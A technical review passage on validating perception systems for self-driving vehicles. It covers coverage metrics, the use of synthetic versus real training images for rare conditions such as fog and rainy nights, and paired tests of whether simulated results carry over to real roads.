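An image shows one moment, while many dangers develop over several seconds. A scenario describes such a sequence, for example a car cutting in from the left. Developers cannot count the share of all possible scenarios they have recorded, because speeds and distances vary continuously and the number is practically infinite. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, count categories such as "cut-in" instead, and attach tags for circumstances such as "lorry involved".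 Their main metric is

coverage(*n*) = Σ min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*)) / (*n* × number of tags × number of categories),

where *N*(*L*, *C*) is the number of scenarios in category *C* with tag *L*, and *n* is the number required. If half the combinations have ten scenarios and the rest have five, coverage is 100% for *n* = 5 and 75% for *n* = 10.

They applied it to HighD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. The data contained over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. With 18 tags, coverage was 100% for *n* = 10 and began to fall at higher values of *n*, partly because two of the categories were uncommon. The tags described vehicle types, positions, speeds and manoeuvres. None described weather or light, so a developer whose ODD includes rain could not use the 100% to claim that the data cover rain.

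A separate metric checks for the opposite problem, recorded events that fall outside the chosen categories. About 75% of the recorded moments belonged to at least one scenario. In the other 25%, no surrounding vehicle fitted any category, or there was no other vehicle at all. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise the score to 100%. That correction is reasonable, but it shows that a broad new category can raise the score without anyone examining what happened in the moments it covers.

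Companies have started to use scenario coverage in their own validation. In *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, March 2026), Nuro, an American developer of self-driving technology, presents it as a way to validate an ODD. Its example is a synthetic scene that software generated from a written description to fill a coverage gap. Such a scene fills the gap once it has the missing combination of tags, so the increase in coverage doesn't show that the scene is realistic or that the vehicle handles it.

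### Coverage in the model's feature space

All these metrics use descriptions that people chose. Another approach measures how much the model's representations of the images vary. A network converts each image into lists of numbers before it gives its answer, and each list is a point in a *feature space*. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) uses the list from the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its answer.

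*Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) uses two such metrics for evaluators who have a test set but no access to the training data. The first is the distance from each image to its 20th-nearest neighbour. If a test set has only ten night images, the 20th neighbour of each night image must be a daytime image, so the distance is probably large. The second divides the feature space into bins and measures the share that contain images. In the paper's experiments with wildlife-camera and driving images, a shortage of night images made it harder to distinguish models trained on night images from models that were not.

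Other geometric measures have faults. Stefani and colleagues note that coverage measured by a convex hull doesn't increase when new data falls inside the hull. Drawing a sphere around each example and adding up the volumes can give a coverage above 100%, because the spheres overlap.

Developers can also use feature spaces to compare whole scenarios. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes checking whether simulated scenarios exist in every part of the space where real ones are dense. *SCOUT* (2025) trains a small model to predict coverage labels from the features that a vehicle's perception system already computes. The training labels come from a large vision-language model, so the small model can learn that model's mistakes.

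Measuring coverage in a feature space can also miss gaps. If a network gives icy and wet roads nearly identical features, images of ice seem to add nothing to a dataset that already includes wet roads, even though this confusion is the reason to test on ice. Retraining the network also changes the features, so developers have to measure coverage again. Feature-space coverage can reveal differences for which nobody wrote an attribute, but developers still need to count the conditions in the ODD.

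### Neuron coverage

The first coverage metrics for neural networks were modeled on a measure from ordinary software testing, the share of a program's code that the tests run. In 2017, a system called DeepXplore introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Later variants divided each neuron's output range into sections or used the most active neurons in each layer.

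The original measure proved too easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100% coverage, and reports unusual behaviour that appeared only in further tests. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found it more promising to measure how far test inputs differ from the training data, though these metrics were also unstable. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven criteria over 210 configurations and found that coverage was not a good indicator of how many faults a test set reveals. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, confirmed that searching for inputs that raise coverage finds fewer defects than using the network's gradients to search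 for errors directly.

Researchers still propose and test new neuron coverage criteria, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) extends the work to language models. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a 2023 criterion that measures how much neuron outputs vary. They argue that a coverage metric should never fall when someone adds a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum. The 2023 criterion fails all three requirements. Two tests that give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100, but adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The criterion's developers proposed skipping tests that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, which changed the score by up to 10.42%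 in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

Even an improved measure of neuron coverage would reveal little about how much of an ODD a dataset covers, because developers cannot assign a meaning to each neuron in advance. Cheng and colleagues noted in 2018 that developers can only try to work out these meanings after training. Knowing that 3% of neurons stayed inactive therefore doesn't help a team decide whether to send a driver out to record fog.

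## Filling gaps in the training data with collected and synthetic images

Suppose the robotaxi company counts its training images by cell and finds four problems inside its ODD.

| Cell | Training images so far |
|---|---|
| Cyclist at night in 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h of rain | 40, from two drives |
| Any road user in fog, with an optical range of 200 to 500 m | None |
| Pedestrian on crutches | 6 |
| Pedestrian in dark clothing over 40 m away, at 5 to 10 lux | 900, but the detector misses half of such pedestrians |

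More images may not solve the last problem. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (Moustafa, Bieshaar et al., 2025) distinguishes *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If a dark coat and the wall behind it have the same brightness in the image, the network has nothing to learn from. The company can check whether more images would help by retraining with only 450 of the 900. If the miss rate stays the same, another 900 of the same kind will probably not help.

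Moustafa and colleagues, from Bosch and the University of Kassel, accept a condition *o* if P(*s* ≥ *τ* | *o*) ≥ 1 − *α*, where *s* is the model's score, *τ* the required score and 1 − *α* the required confidence. Six images of people on crutches are too few to estimate this probability. For conditions that fail, the researchers propose a loop of generating training images, retraining and testing again. They present this as a concept, without experiments.

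### Recording the missing conditions

The most direct way to fill a gap is to send a car out to collect the missing images. Maps help with finding road layouts, as in Darmstadt, but weather is harder to plan for. *FogDrive* (2026) is a synthetic dataset because developers can't control the density of real fog, and light and traffic change along with it. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, add that fewer people and vehicles are out in fog, so each image contains fewer examples of them.

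Suppose 2% of driving hours are dark and rainy enough for the first cell, and a car passes one cyclist an hour in those conditions. Recording 300 cyclists would then take 15,000 hours of driving at random. If drivers go out only after dark when rain is forecast, and the forecast is right half the time, they need 600 hours. At $100 an hour, that reduces the cost before labelling from $1.5 million to $60,000. The company could pay cyclists to ride past, but would then have many images of a few people. It cannot safely record a child running out in front of a moving car.

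A company with a fleet may already have the recordings it needs. Engineers can search its logs by time, place and rain reading, or use a model to look for objects that match a description. The company pays for the search and the labels but not for new driving. A search that relies on the vehicle's own detector cannot find the cyclists the detector missed.

In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe an NVIDIA model that predicted a car's path from its front camera but did poorly around pedestrians and cyclists and on sharp left turns. They found 1,000 clips of these situations in unlabelled logs, kept 400 for testing and used the rest for training, along with 3,000 synthetic versions in different weather. As they raised the number of synthetic clips to about 2% of the number of ordinary training clips, the prediction error fell from 0.774 to 0.692 around pedestrians and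 cyclists and from 1.269 to 1.186 on left turns. The error on general driving barely changed. Labels were easy to get because the recordings already contained the path the car took, whereas a pedestrian detector would also need a box round every pedestrian.

### Altering images the company already has

For the fog cell, a program can add fog to clear images. It needs the distance *d* to whatever each pixel shows, which Mohamed and Huang estimate with a neural network. It then replaces the pixel's brightness *J* with

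*I* = *tJ* + (1 − *t*)*A*,

where *A* is the brightness of the fog and *t* is the share of light that gets through, which depends on *d* and the optical range. Take a coat with a brightness of 40, in fog with a brightness of 200. At 50 m, with an optical range of 200 m, the coat's brightness becomes about 125.

Adding fog to existing images takes little work, and the original boxes still fit because nothing has moved, but some may now contain nothing visible. In *FogDrive*'s densest fog, the optical range is 50 m. The same coat at 80 m would differ from the fog by about one brightness level out of 255, and a detector trained on that box would learn to report pedestrians in blank fog. The program should remove such labels. The altered images also keep their clear-weather traffic, and drivers who would use headlights in real fog have them off.

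Generative models can make larger changes. A *diffusion model* produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt and other inputs. *HG-Lane* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to add snow, rain and fog to ordinary road images, or to change the lighting to night or dusk. To keep the lane labels valid, the researchers guide the model with the original image's edges and the labelled lane lines. For night and dusk, they fix the outlines before changing the colours. When they reversed the order, lanes disappeared from the images while the labels stayed. The method doesn't change the road layout, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that keeping every lane in place may bias the detector towards those positions.

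Other programs insert objects into real video. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that places a 3D model of an object, such as a bus, in the video and then uses a generative model to add matching shadows and reflections. The label is exact because the program sets the object's position. The robotaxi company could add people on crutches this way if it had realistic 3D models of them and of how they move.

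### Rendering scenes in a simulator

A simulator builds the whole scene from 3D models and calculates what each sensor would record. *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hallyburton, Hunt and Pajic, 2026) uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The user writes a file that specifies the map, weather, traffic and sensors, and can repeat the same scene with one of these changed. The paper's two labelled datasets took under an hour to produce and together contain 500,000 images, nearly a terabyte of data.

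The labels come from the simulator's record of where every object is, but that record includes objects hidden behind buildings. Hallyburton and colleagues therefore compare the expected distance to each object with the distance that a simulated depth camera or lidar (a laser scanner) measures. If something nearer blocks the view completely, they delete the label.

Simulators are well suited to dangerous events and new camera positions. In one test, a camera-based detector trained on views from vehicles scored 0.51 for cars seen from vehicles but zero for cars seen from roadside cameras. Both the training and test images were simulated, so the result shows that viewpoint matters but not that the images prepare a detector for real streets. Someone also has to build every object and surface, and Ren and colleagues consider such simulators insufficiently photorealistic and hard to extend to rare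 conditions. Reconstructing a 3D scene from a real recording gives more realistic images, but they degrade when the virtual camera moves far from the original route, and the weather is hard to change.

### Generating scenes with world models

A *world model* is a generative model trained on video to produce how a scene looks as it unfolds. NVIDIA's version learned from 20,000 hours of driving on top of a general video model. Ren and colleagues use it as follows:

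1. A program draws the labelled lanes, signs, vehicles and people from a recording as a simple animation from the camera's viewpoint.
2. A language model rewrites the description of the scene, for example from a clear evening to fog.
3. The world model generates a realistic video that follows the animation and the new description.
4. A related model adds the views from the other cameras.
5. A model that can interpret video looks for faults such as vanishing objects and rejects the clip if it finds any. It rejected 3% of clips.

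The new video reuses the labels from step 1. Step 5 checks only the video, so a clip can pass even if a labelled cyclist never appears in it.

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a system based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. The system produces camera and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather or time of day with a text prompt or convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo vehicle's sensors would record. Because Genie 3 was trained on a large, varied set of videos, the system can generate scenes that Waymo's fleet never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo gives no figures on whether training with these scenes improves perception.

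Computing is the main cost of generating synthetic images. *FrozenDrive* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.97 seconds per frame for each denoising step on one data-centre GPU, so 10,000 frames at 30 steps each would take about 81 hours. Simpler images can be cheap. Each accepted synthetic image cost about 2.25 cents in *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025), which trained a model to spot bubbles in laboratory images.

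### Results on real images

Four of these groups added synthetic images to training sets and then tested the models on real images of the conditions they had simulated. Scores are out of 100, using F1 for lane detection and mAP for object detection. mAP is an average over object classes that is higher when a model finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. The experiments differ too much to compare scores between rows.

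| Task and training data | Real test condition | No synthetic images | Simple filters or added fog | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes, NVIDIA clips | Rain | 45.8 | 48.3 | 50.6 |
| | Fog | 52.4 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| | Night | 54.7 | 55.8 | 58.1 |
| Objects, nuScenes | Night | 6.6 | 7.4 | 18.2 |
| | Rain | 31.6 | 30.8 | 35.2 |
| Lanes, CULane | Snow | 35.4 | – | 55.7 |
| | Rain | 74.8 | – | 77.6 |
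| | Fog | 50.0 | – | 65.6 |
| | Night | 22.5 | – | 60.0 |
| | Dusk | 20.8 | – | 69.3 |
| Objects, Waymo images | Fog | 6.5 | 6.3 | – |

The NVIDIA rows come from Ren and colleagues, who trained on 2,000 real clips and an equal number of synthetic ones. Simple image filters at the same ratio produced about half as much gain in rain and fog. The gain also shrank as real data increased. With one synthetic clip for every two real ones, the fog score rose by 9.4% of its original value when there were 2,000 real clips, and by 2.4% when there were 20,000. Adding more synthetic data sometimes lowered the score. In a test of vehicle detection with six cameras, the fog score rose from 32.0 to 32.8 with one synthetic clip for every two real ones, then fell to 31.7 when the numbers were equal.

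For the nuScenes rows, Jeong and colleagues trained on 19,685 samples from normal conditions, replacing 15% of them with synthetic night versions or 26% with synthetic rain versions. Their baseline had 20 fewer rounds of training than the other models, so it is fairer to compare the generator with the filters. The generator's results are still clearly better, at 18.2 against 7.4 at night. But the generator was trained on a dataset that includes real night and rain scenes, which were not in the detector's training data. A company with no images of a condition can't expect the same gain unless its generator has learned about that condition from other data.

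For the CULane rows, Zhao and colleagues used 3,500 ordinary images and 3,500 generated ones for each of the five other conditions. The gains are large, but each was measured on only 200 real test images. Performance in snow improved by 20 points on real images and 39 on generated ones, so a developer who tested only on generated snow would have expected almost twice the real benefit.

Mohamed and Huang had the least success, even with 270,000 training images. Their detector did slightly worse on 1,140 real fog images after training on artificial fog of one density, and it did worse still after training on several densities, scoring 5.9. *FogDrive* reports that several densities worked better than one, but it tested this in its own artificial fog. A model that Mohamed and Huang trained on only about 800 of the real fog images scored 25.5 on the held-out ones. Some of that advantage must come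 from training on images that shared cameras and places with the test images, but the result shows how much a few hundred suitable real images can help.

They also tried training on artificial fog first and real fog afterwards, which lowered the result from 25.5 to between 24.5 and 24.9. Increasing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) tenfold in the second stage raised the result to between 25.7 and 26.1. The 25.5 comes from training at the ordinary rate, so part of this small gain may be due to the higher rate.

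Unequal training time also affects other comparisons. Zeng and colleagues point out that earlier studies often trained on synthetic data and then on real data, which doubled the total training. When they trained a model twice as long on real data alone, it scored 38.4 on nuScenes, while models trained with data from four earlier generators scored between 35.4 and 38.1. Their own method added 420 edited samples to 28,130 real ones. At a higher image resolution, it raised the score from 36.1 to 40.7 after standard training and from 43.1 to 44.5 after training three times as long. Pasting the objects in without shadows or reflections gave scores of 40.1 and 43.1, which kept most of the gain after standard training but none after the longer training.

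### How synthetic training data go wrong

An image generator can lack the same training examples as the detector it is meant to help. Jeong and colleagues ran a detector trained on real images over generated versions of labelled scenes. Its score for cars was 56.9 on the real images and 38.6 on the generated ones. The score for bicycles, which make up 1% of the labelled objects in nuScenes, fell from 36.1 to 9.2, and the score for construction vehicles fell from 11.4 to 0.7. The generator had been trained with extra weight on rare objects. Without that weighting, the bicycle score on generated images was 1.9. The robotaxi company could therefore order images of 10,000 cyclists in the rain and get bicycles that are in the right places but barely recognisable.

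Generated examples of a rare condition can also be too alike. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026), which covers images of physical trauma, concludes that generators tend to produce simplified, typical cases. Using up to ten synthetic images for each real one did not reliably help. Changing only the weather in driving footage also limits variety. Ren and colleagues produced about 16,000 clips from 2,000 labelled recordings, but the clips still contain only 2,000 arrangements of streets and traffic. A coverage count would show a full cell of foggy clips without revealing this repetition.

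Detectors can also learn faults that occur only in synthetic images. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), performance generally fell once synthetic images exceeded 25 to 50% of the training data. When the training data was entirely synthetic, the score on camouflaged objects was 54.9 with one image generator and 30.0 with another, so no single mixing ratio suits every generator. In the bubble experiment, replacing up to a quarter of a fixed set of 2,240 images with synthetic ones reduced the number of real images needed but hardly changed accuracy.

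Adding rare objects can upset the proportions of a dataset. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) describes a set of synthetic satellite images that matched the real share of river pixels but had rivers in too many images. With synthetic images as half its training data, the model became worse at identifying rivers. Similarly, a set of road images could have the right total number of cyclists but show one in nearly every rainy scene, which could train a detector to associate rain with cyclists.

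Synthetic images that look realistic can still have these problems. In Mohamed and Huang's study, 22 people compared fog from the new method with fog from an older one and preferred the new fog 93% of the time. Pre-training on the new fog gave a detection score of 27.2, compared with 27.9 for the older fog, and the difference was not significant.

### Choosing a remedy for each cell

These results support a rule that a developer can apply to one cell at a time:

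1. **Check the sensors.** If they don't record the information that the detector needs, change the sensors or the driving limits, or drop the cell from the ODD.
2. **Set aside real test images.** Without them, the developer cannot tell whether synthetic training data worked, unless it can separately justify using synthetic images as test evidence.
3. **Try synthetic training data** if the method can reproduce the condition and keep the labels correct. Compare several mixing ratios with equal training time. Synthetic data suffice if the detector meets its requirement on the real test images and no other cell gets worse.
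4. **Collect real training data** if synthetic data fail this test, or if no available generator can produce recognisable examples.
5. **Drop the cell** if the developer cannot obtain enough evidence at an acceptable cost. This works only if the vehicle can recognise the condition and respond safely, or if something keeps the condition away from the vehicle.

The robotaxi company should send drivers out on rainy nights to collect test images of cyclists, and try altering its daytime images of cyclists to look like rainy nights for training. It could do the same for fog. Alternatively, since a roadside meter can detect fog without the camera, it could raise the minimum visibility for driving from 200 m to 500 m and accept that its cars will be idle for more hours.

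The company can't exclude people on crutches from the ODD, because they will use the streets whatever it permits. It needs real recordings of them, perhaps made with paid volunteers, and can add images with inserted figures if these improve the results on people who were not in the training images. For dark clothing at 5 lux, it should first try a thermal camera or a lower speed at night, since driving slower would shorten the distance at which the taxi has to detect a pedestrian. If neither is enough, it can raise the minimum light level in the ODD.

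## Testing whether synthetic images can stand in for real ones

The robotaxi company has no real images of its fog cell, but it could generate 3,000 foggy street scenes, run the detector on them and count the misses. A good result would show that the detector works on generated images. To treat this as evidence about the road, the company must also show that the detector would do as well on real images of those scenes. Engineers use the term *domain gap* for the differences between generated and real images that stop results from carrying over.

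Differences between synthetic and real images matter more in testing than in training. A detector trained on poor synthetic images will do badly on real test images, so the company will find out. But if the test images are synthetic and poor, they can hide a failure that no later test catches.

### Appearance, statistics and errors

Synthetic and real images can agree in appearance, in their statistics, or in the errors a model makes on them.

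People or programs can grade *appearance*. *RealWeather* (2026) grades videos with added fog on a scale of 1 to 5. To get a 5, a video must look completely real, with fog that hides distant buildings but leaves the nearby road visible. The criteria don't include an optical range, so a video could get a 5 with fog half as dense as the test requires.

Programs that add weather to images can also change what is in the scene. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) classifies the ways such images fail. About 28% of the failures for snow involved altered content, compared with 10% for fog. If a program erases a pedestrian but keeps the label, the test will count a miss even though there was no pedestrian to detect.

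The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common statistic for comparing sets of images, measures how much the averages and spreads of features computed by a neural network differ between two sets. It is zero if they match. *Controllable Radar Simulation with Waveform Parameter Embedding* (2025) reports FIDs of 35.8 and 47.1 between real radar data and radar data simulated from lidar and camera recordings. These figures don't show whether any particular pedestrian is detectable, and a rare kind of object could be missing without much effect on the averages.

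Agreement in *errors* means that the same model fails on the same cases in the real and synthetic sets. Only this kind of agreement directly supports an assurance claim, because the claim is about how often the model fails on real inputs. Agreement in appearance or statistics helps only if it predicts agreement in errors, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) found that FID and another perceptual measure were strong indicators of whether a detector responded similarly to real and rendered images. But *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) cites an analysis in which the same two measures correlated poorly with performance.

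How closely a synthetic image resembles its target can be a poor guide to how a perception model will respond to it. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) compared images from ten generators with their rendered targets, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. The best generator scored 0.59, but the road area a model marked in that generator's images had an overlap of only 0.38 with the area marked in the real ones. Another generator's images were visible failures and scored 0.25, yet the overlap was 0.58.

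### Comparing failures case by case

A paired test measures agreement in errors:

1. Choose real scenes with known labels that nobody used to build or tune the simulator or the model.
2. Recreate each scene synthetically, with the same camera, objects, light and weather.
3. Run the same model on both versions and apply the same pass mark.
4. Sort the pairs by whether the model was right on both versions, on one or on neither.
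5. Examine the disagreements, and report the counts for each cell of the ODD.

Suppose the company does this for 1,000 scenes.

| | Correct on synthetic | Wrong on synthetic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on real | 905 | 45 | 950 |
| Wrong on real | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The detector is 95% accurate on both the real and synthetic sets, and the two results agree for 91% of scenes. But the synthetic test found only five of the 50 real failures, and chance alone would find two or three. Of the 950 scenes that the detector passed in simulation, it failed 4.7% in reality, compared with 5% of all scenes. A pass in simulation is therefore almost useless for predicting whether the detector will pass the real scene.

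The 45 scenes in the lower left of the table are cases of *false confidence*, which can put a dangerous vehicle on the road. The 45 in the upper right are *false alarms*, which waste engineers' time. Both terms come from *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies. The review recommends reporting both rates and separating routine cases from those near the pass mark. Of the 235 studies, 132 made a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality, but only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates.

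One could object that the company's claim is about the overall miss rate, which the simulation got right. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) similarly defines a simulator's "risk estimation fidelity" by comparing risk estimates from synthetic and real data. Running more tests reduces the random error in each estimate, but reducing a systematic difference between them requires a better simulator.

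Equal average failure rates on synthetic and real images are weak evidence that one can stand in for the other if the failures have different causes. For example, the synthetic failures might come from badly drawn bicycles and the real ones from glare. In a district with twice as many cyclists, the synthetic failure rate would then rise, but the real one might not. The two rates would match only for the mix of scenes in the paired test.

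Overlapping failures also let a developer learn more from a small number of real tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues' Sim2Val method does this with *control variates*. The developer tests a few scenes both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. If the paired scenes are harder than average in simulation, the developer lowers the estimate of the real failure rate. With unlimited simulation, the variance of that estimate is multiplied by 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between real and synthetic failures. In the table *ρ* is 0.05, so the variance falls by 0.3%. If 45 of the 50 failures had overlapped, *ρ* would be 0.89, and the estimate would be as precise as one from five times as many real tests without simulation. The method assumes that the extra scenes come from the same distribution as the paired ones.

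### The size of the gap in bad weather

For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) drove about 700 km around Beijing in winter with a camera, a lidar and two radars. They trained car detectors on clear-weather recordings, then tested them on recordings of real bad weather and on clear-weather recordings with simulated bad weather added. The scores below are average precision out of 100, and the ranges cover different simulation programs.

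| Sensor | Condition | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Fog | 7.9 | 22.7 to 30.6 |
| | Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 to 22.4 |
| Lidar | Fog | 37.6 | 24.4 |
| | Moderate snow | 58.2 | 18.6 to 33.2 |
| Radar (Arbe) | Fog | 9.0 | 28.6 |
| | Moderate snow | 44.1 | 13.8 to 28.9 |

The table omits one program's camera results. They were 38.8 in every condition, which suggests that the program left the camera images unchanged.

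In fog, the simulated tests were far too easy for the camera and the radar, and too hard for the lidar. A developer therefore could not correct the simulated scores by subtracting the same amount from each.

However, Wang and colleagues did not pair the scenes, so the differences also reflect different streets and traffic. The lidar score is 33.2 for snow, strong light and tunnels alike, so it is probably the score on unaltered recordings. If so, the detector did much better in real snow than in clear weather, presumably because the snowy scenes were easier in other ways, a difference that a paired test removes.

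Lindström and colleagues paired real camera images with synthetic versions made by a neural renderer, which learns a 3D scene from recordings. They held the real images out of the renderer's training and ran three detectors on both versions. To measure *detection agreement*, they scored each set of detections as if the other were the correct answer and averaged the two scores. Agreement was 46, 55 and 77 out of 100 for the three detectors, even though all three received the same images. Validating a simulator for one detector therefore does not validate it for another, and a developer who retrains the detector has to repeat the comparison.

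Detection agreement also counts objects that the detector found in both versions, so the score can be high even when the failures in the two versions hardly overlap, as in the table of 1,000 scenes. A developer should therefore count the failures separately.

The researchers then trained the detectors further on rendered images, which raised agreement to between 59 and 79. The higher agreement makes the simulator more useful for testing, but the evidence applies only if the company deploys the retrained detector. Two of the three detectors also lost accuracy on real images, one falling from 38.6 to 35.1 and the other from 32.2 to 31.2.

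*NeuroNCAP* (2024) compared rendered and real versions of 14 driving sequences. One driving model had nearly the same detection score on both, and another model's scores differed by about three points. These scores are averages, so they don't show whether each model made the same mistakes on rendered images as on real ones. The study covered only daytime scenes without heavy rain, because neural renderers could not yet reproduce lens flare and spray.

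Synthetic tests can also favour the wrong design. When Mohamed and Huang tested in artificial fog, training on a mixture of fog densities looked better than training on a single density because it needed 25% less data for comparable results. On real fog, however, the mixture did worse than the single density.

### The same answer for different reasons

A model can give the same output on a real image and its synthetic counterpart while relying on different parts of each. For example, a steering model might follow the lane markings in the real image and a faulty patch of sky in the synthetic one. The steering angles may match in this scene but differ in another where the sky has no such patch.

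Safaei and colleagues tested whether a model's output depends on the same parts of a real image and its generated version. For each image, they searched for a small change that shifted the output by a set amount, then used the changed pixels as a map of what the output depended on. They compared the maps for 96 real scenes with those for ten generated versions of each scene, using models for steering, road area and lane lines. In 426 of the 2,880 comparisons, the images and outputs ranked as close matches but the maps ranked as poor ones. On 60 further scenes, agreement in output had almost no correlation with the distance between the maps (−0.07 to −0.02).

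These maps are noisy. For two of the three models, the generators ranked differently when the maps were made a second way. Safaei and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate. The robotaxi company could use it to choose which matching pairs to examine, but would still need the failure counts to support its claim.

### What assessors ask of simulation evidence

Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, pointed out that a simulator adequate for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception. A planning test requires the pedestrian's position, but a perception test also requires accurate reflections, materials and sensor noise.

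Lambertenghi and colleagues summarise two sets of official expectations. Guidelines from the UN's vehicle-regulation body recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any extrapolation beyond the scenarios compared. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, combines checks on the simulation model with physical tests, but its procedure lets manufacturers assume idealised perception, so a pass does not establish that the car's camera would have detected the obstacle.

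In June 2026, when the UN texts on automated driving were due for a vote, a proposed amendment added paragraph 5.2.1.8.1 on simulation toolchains. A toolchain includes every program from the scene description to the pass/fail result. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the paragraph requires manufacturers to document the scope of each toolchain and identify its limitations. The draft guidance for the same texts includes frameworks for judging the credibility of simulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*).

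For the robotaxi company, a useful entry would be specific enough to show which tests the toolchain can't support. It might state that the toolchain adds fog to daytime images from one camera model, that engineers compared this fog with real fog down to an optical range of 500 m, and that the toolchain doesn't simulate headlights or water on the lens. An assessor could then see that a simulated pass at 200 m relies on extrapolation and that a pass at night has no support. The company would also need to record the versions of the detector and simulator, since an update to either can change how closely simulated results match real ones.

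### Validating a simulator where real data are scarce

The cells that most need synthetic tests have the fewest real images to check the simulator against. The robotaxi company has 40 images of cyclists on rainy nights. If the detector misses the cyclist in 5% of them, the company has two real failures to compare with the synthetic ones, which is too few to measure how much the two sets overlap.

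Collecting enough real failures to validate a simulator could take more data than testing the detector without one. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 100, the company needs about 3,000 real cases to collect 30 misses, while about 300 independent cases without a miss would directly support a miss rate below 1%. A simulator reduces real testing only if its validation in well-recorded cells also holds in other cells.

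#### Extrapolating from the edge of the real data

The company could validate its artificial fog at the densities for which it has recordings and assume that the trend continues in denser fog. Suppose the real miss rate exceeds the simulated one by one percentage point at an optical range of 1,000 m and by two points at 500 m. A straight line through these values predicts a gap of 2.6 points at 200 m. A gap proportional to the density of the fog would fit both values just as exactly, but it would reach five points at 200 m.

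With more recordings, the company could hide the foggiest ones from the engineers, have them predict the results, and compare those predictions with the actual results. A correct prediction would support extrapolating slightly beyond the recorded fog, but not to effects that appear only in denser fog, such as drivers switching on fog lamps. Statistical methods don't remove this limit either. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest conformal prediction, which uses paired results to put a margin around a simulated one, but its standard guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the paired ones, and they aren't if the fog is denser than any in the recordings.

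#### Modelling the physics of the sensor

Engineers have more reason to trust an extrapolation if the simulator follows physical laws whose parameters they can measure separately. In *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles*, Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) built the weakening of laser light by weather into a generative model. The model's simulated lidar data closely matched real intensity patterns in snow and rain. This statistical match makes it more plausible that a perception system would make similar errors on simulated and real data, but it does not measure those errors.

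Physics describes the light that reaches the sensor, but even a correct formula needs the right values for the scene, such as the brightness of the fog. No physical law describes how a neural network responds to that light, so a small error in a synthetic image can have a large effect on the network's output.

Developers can also insert virtual obstacles into real images. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), such mixed images were consistently closer to real camera input than fully simulated ones. The method helps with rare objects, but it still requires real recordings of the weather.

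#### Making fog and rain in a chamber

A weather chamber exposes a real sensor to real droplets on demand, but only three of the 235 studies in the review used one. Segonne and Duthon (2023), in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, used a French chamber to validate simulated fog. They filmed 100 pedestrians with varied clothes and objects walking through a small street scene, in clear air and in fog. They then added fog to the clear images using the standard formula and ran the same detector on both kinds of foggy image.

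The detector scored 6 to 13% lower in the computed fog. The researchers attribute this partly to a poor estimate of the background brightness, which made the computed fog look denser. They compared overall scores, so the result doesn't show whether the detector missed the same people in both kinds of fog. The detector's score also varied by up to 15% within the chamber, where the optical range was set to 23 m but drifted between 19 and 26 m.

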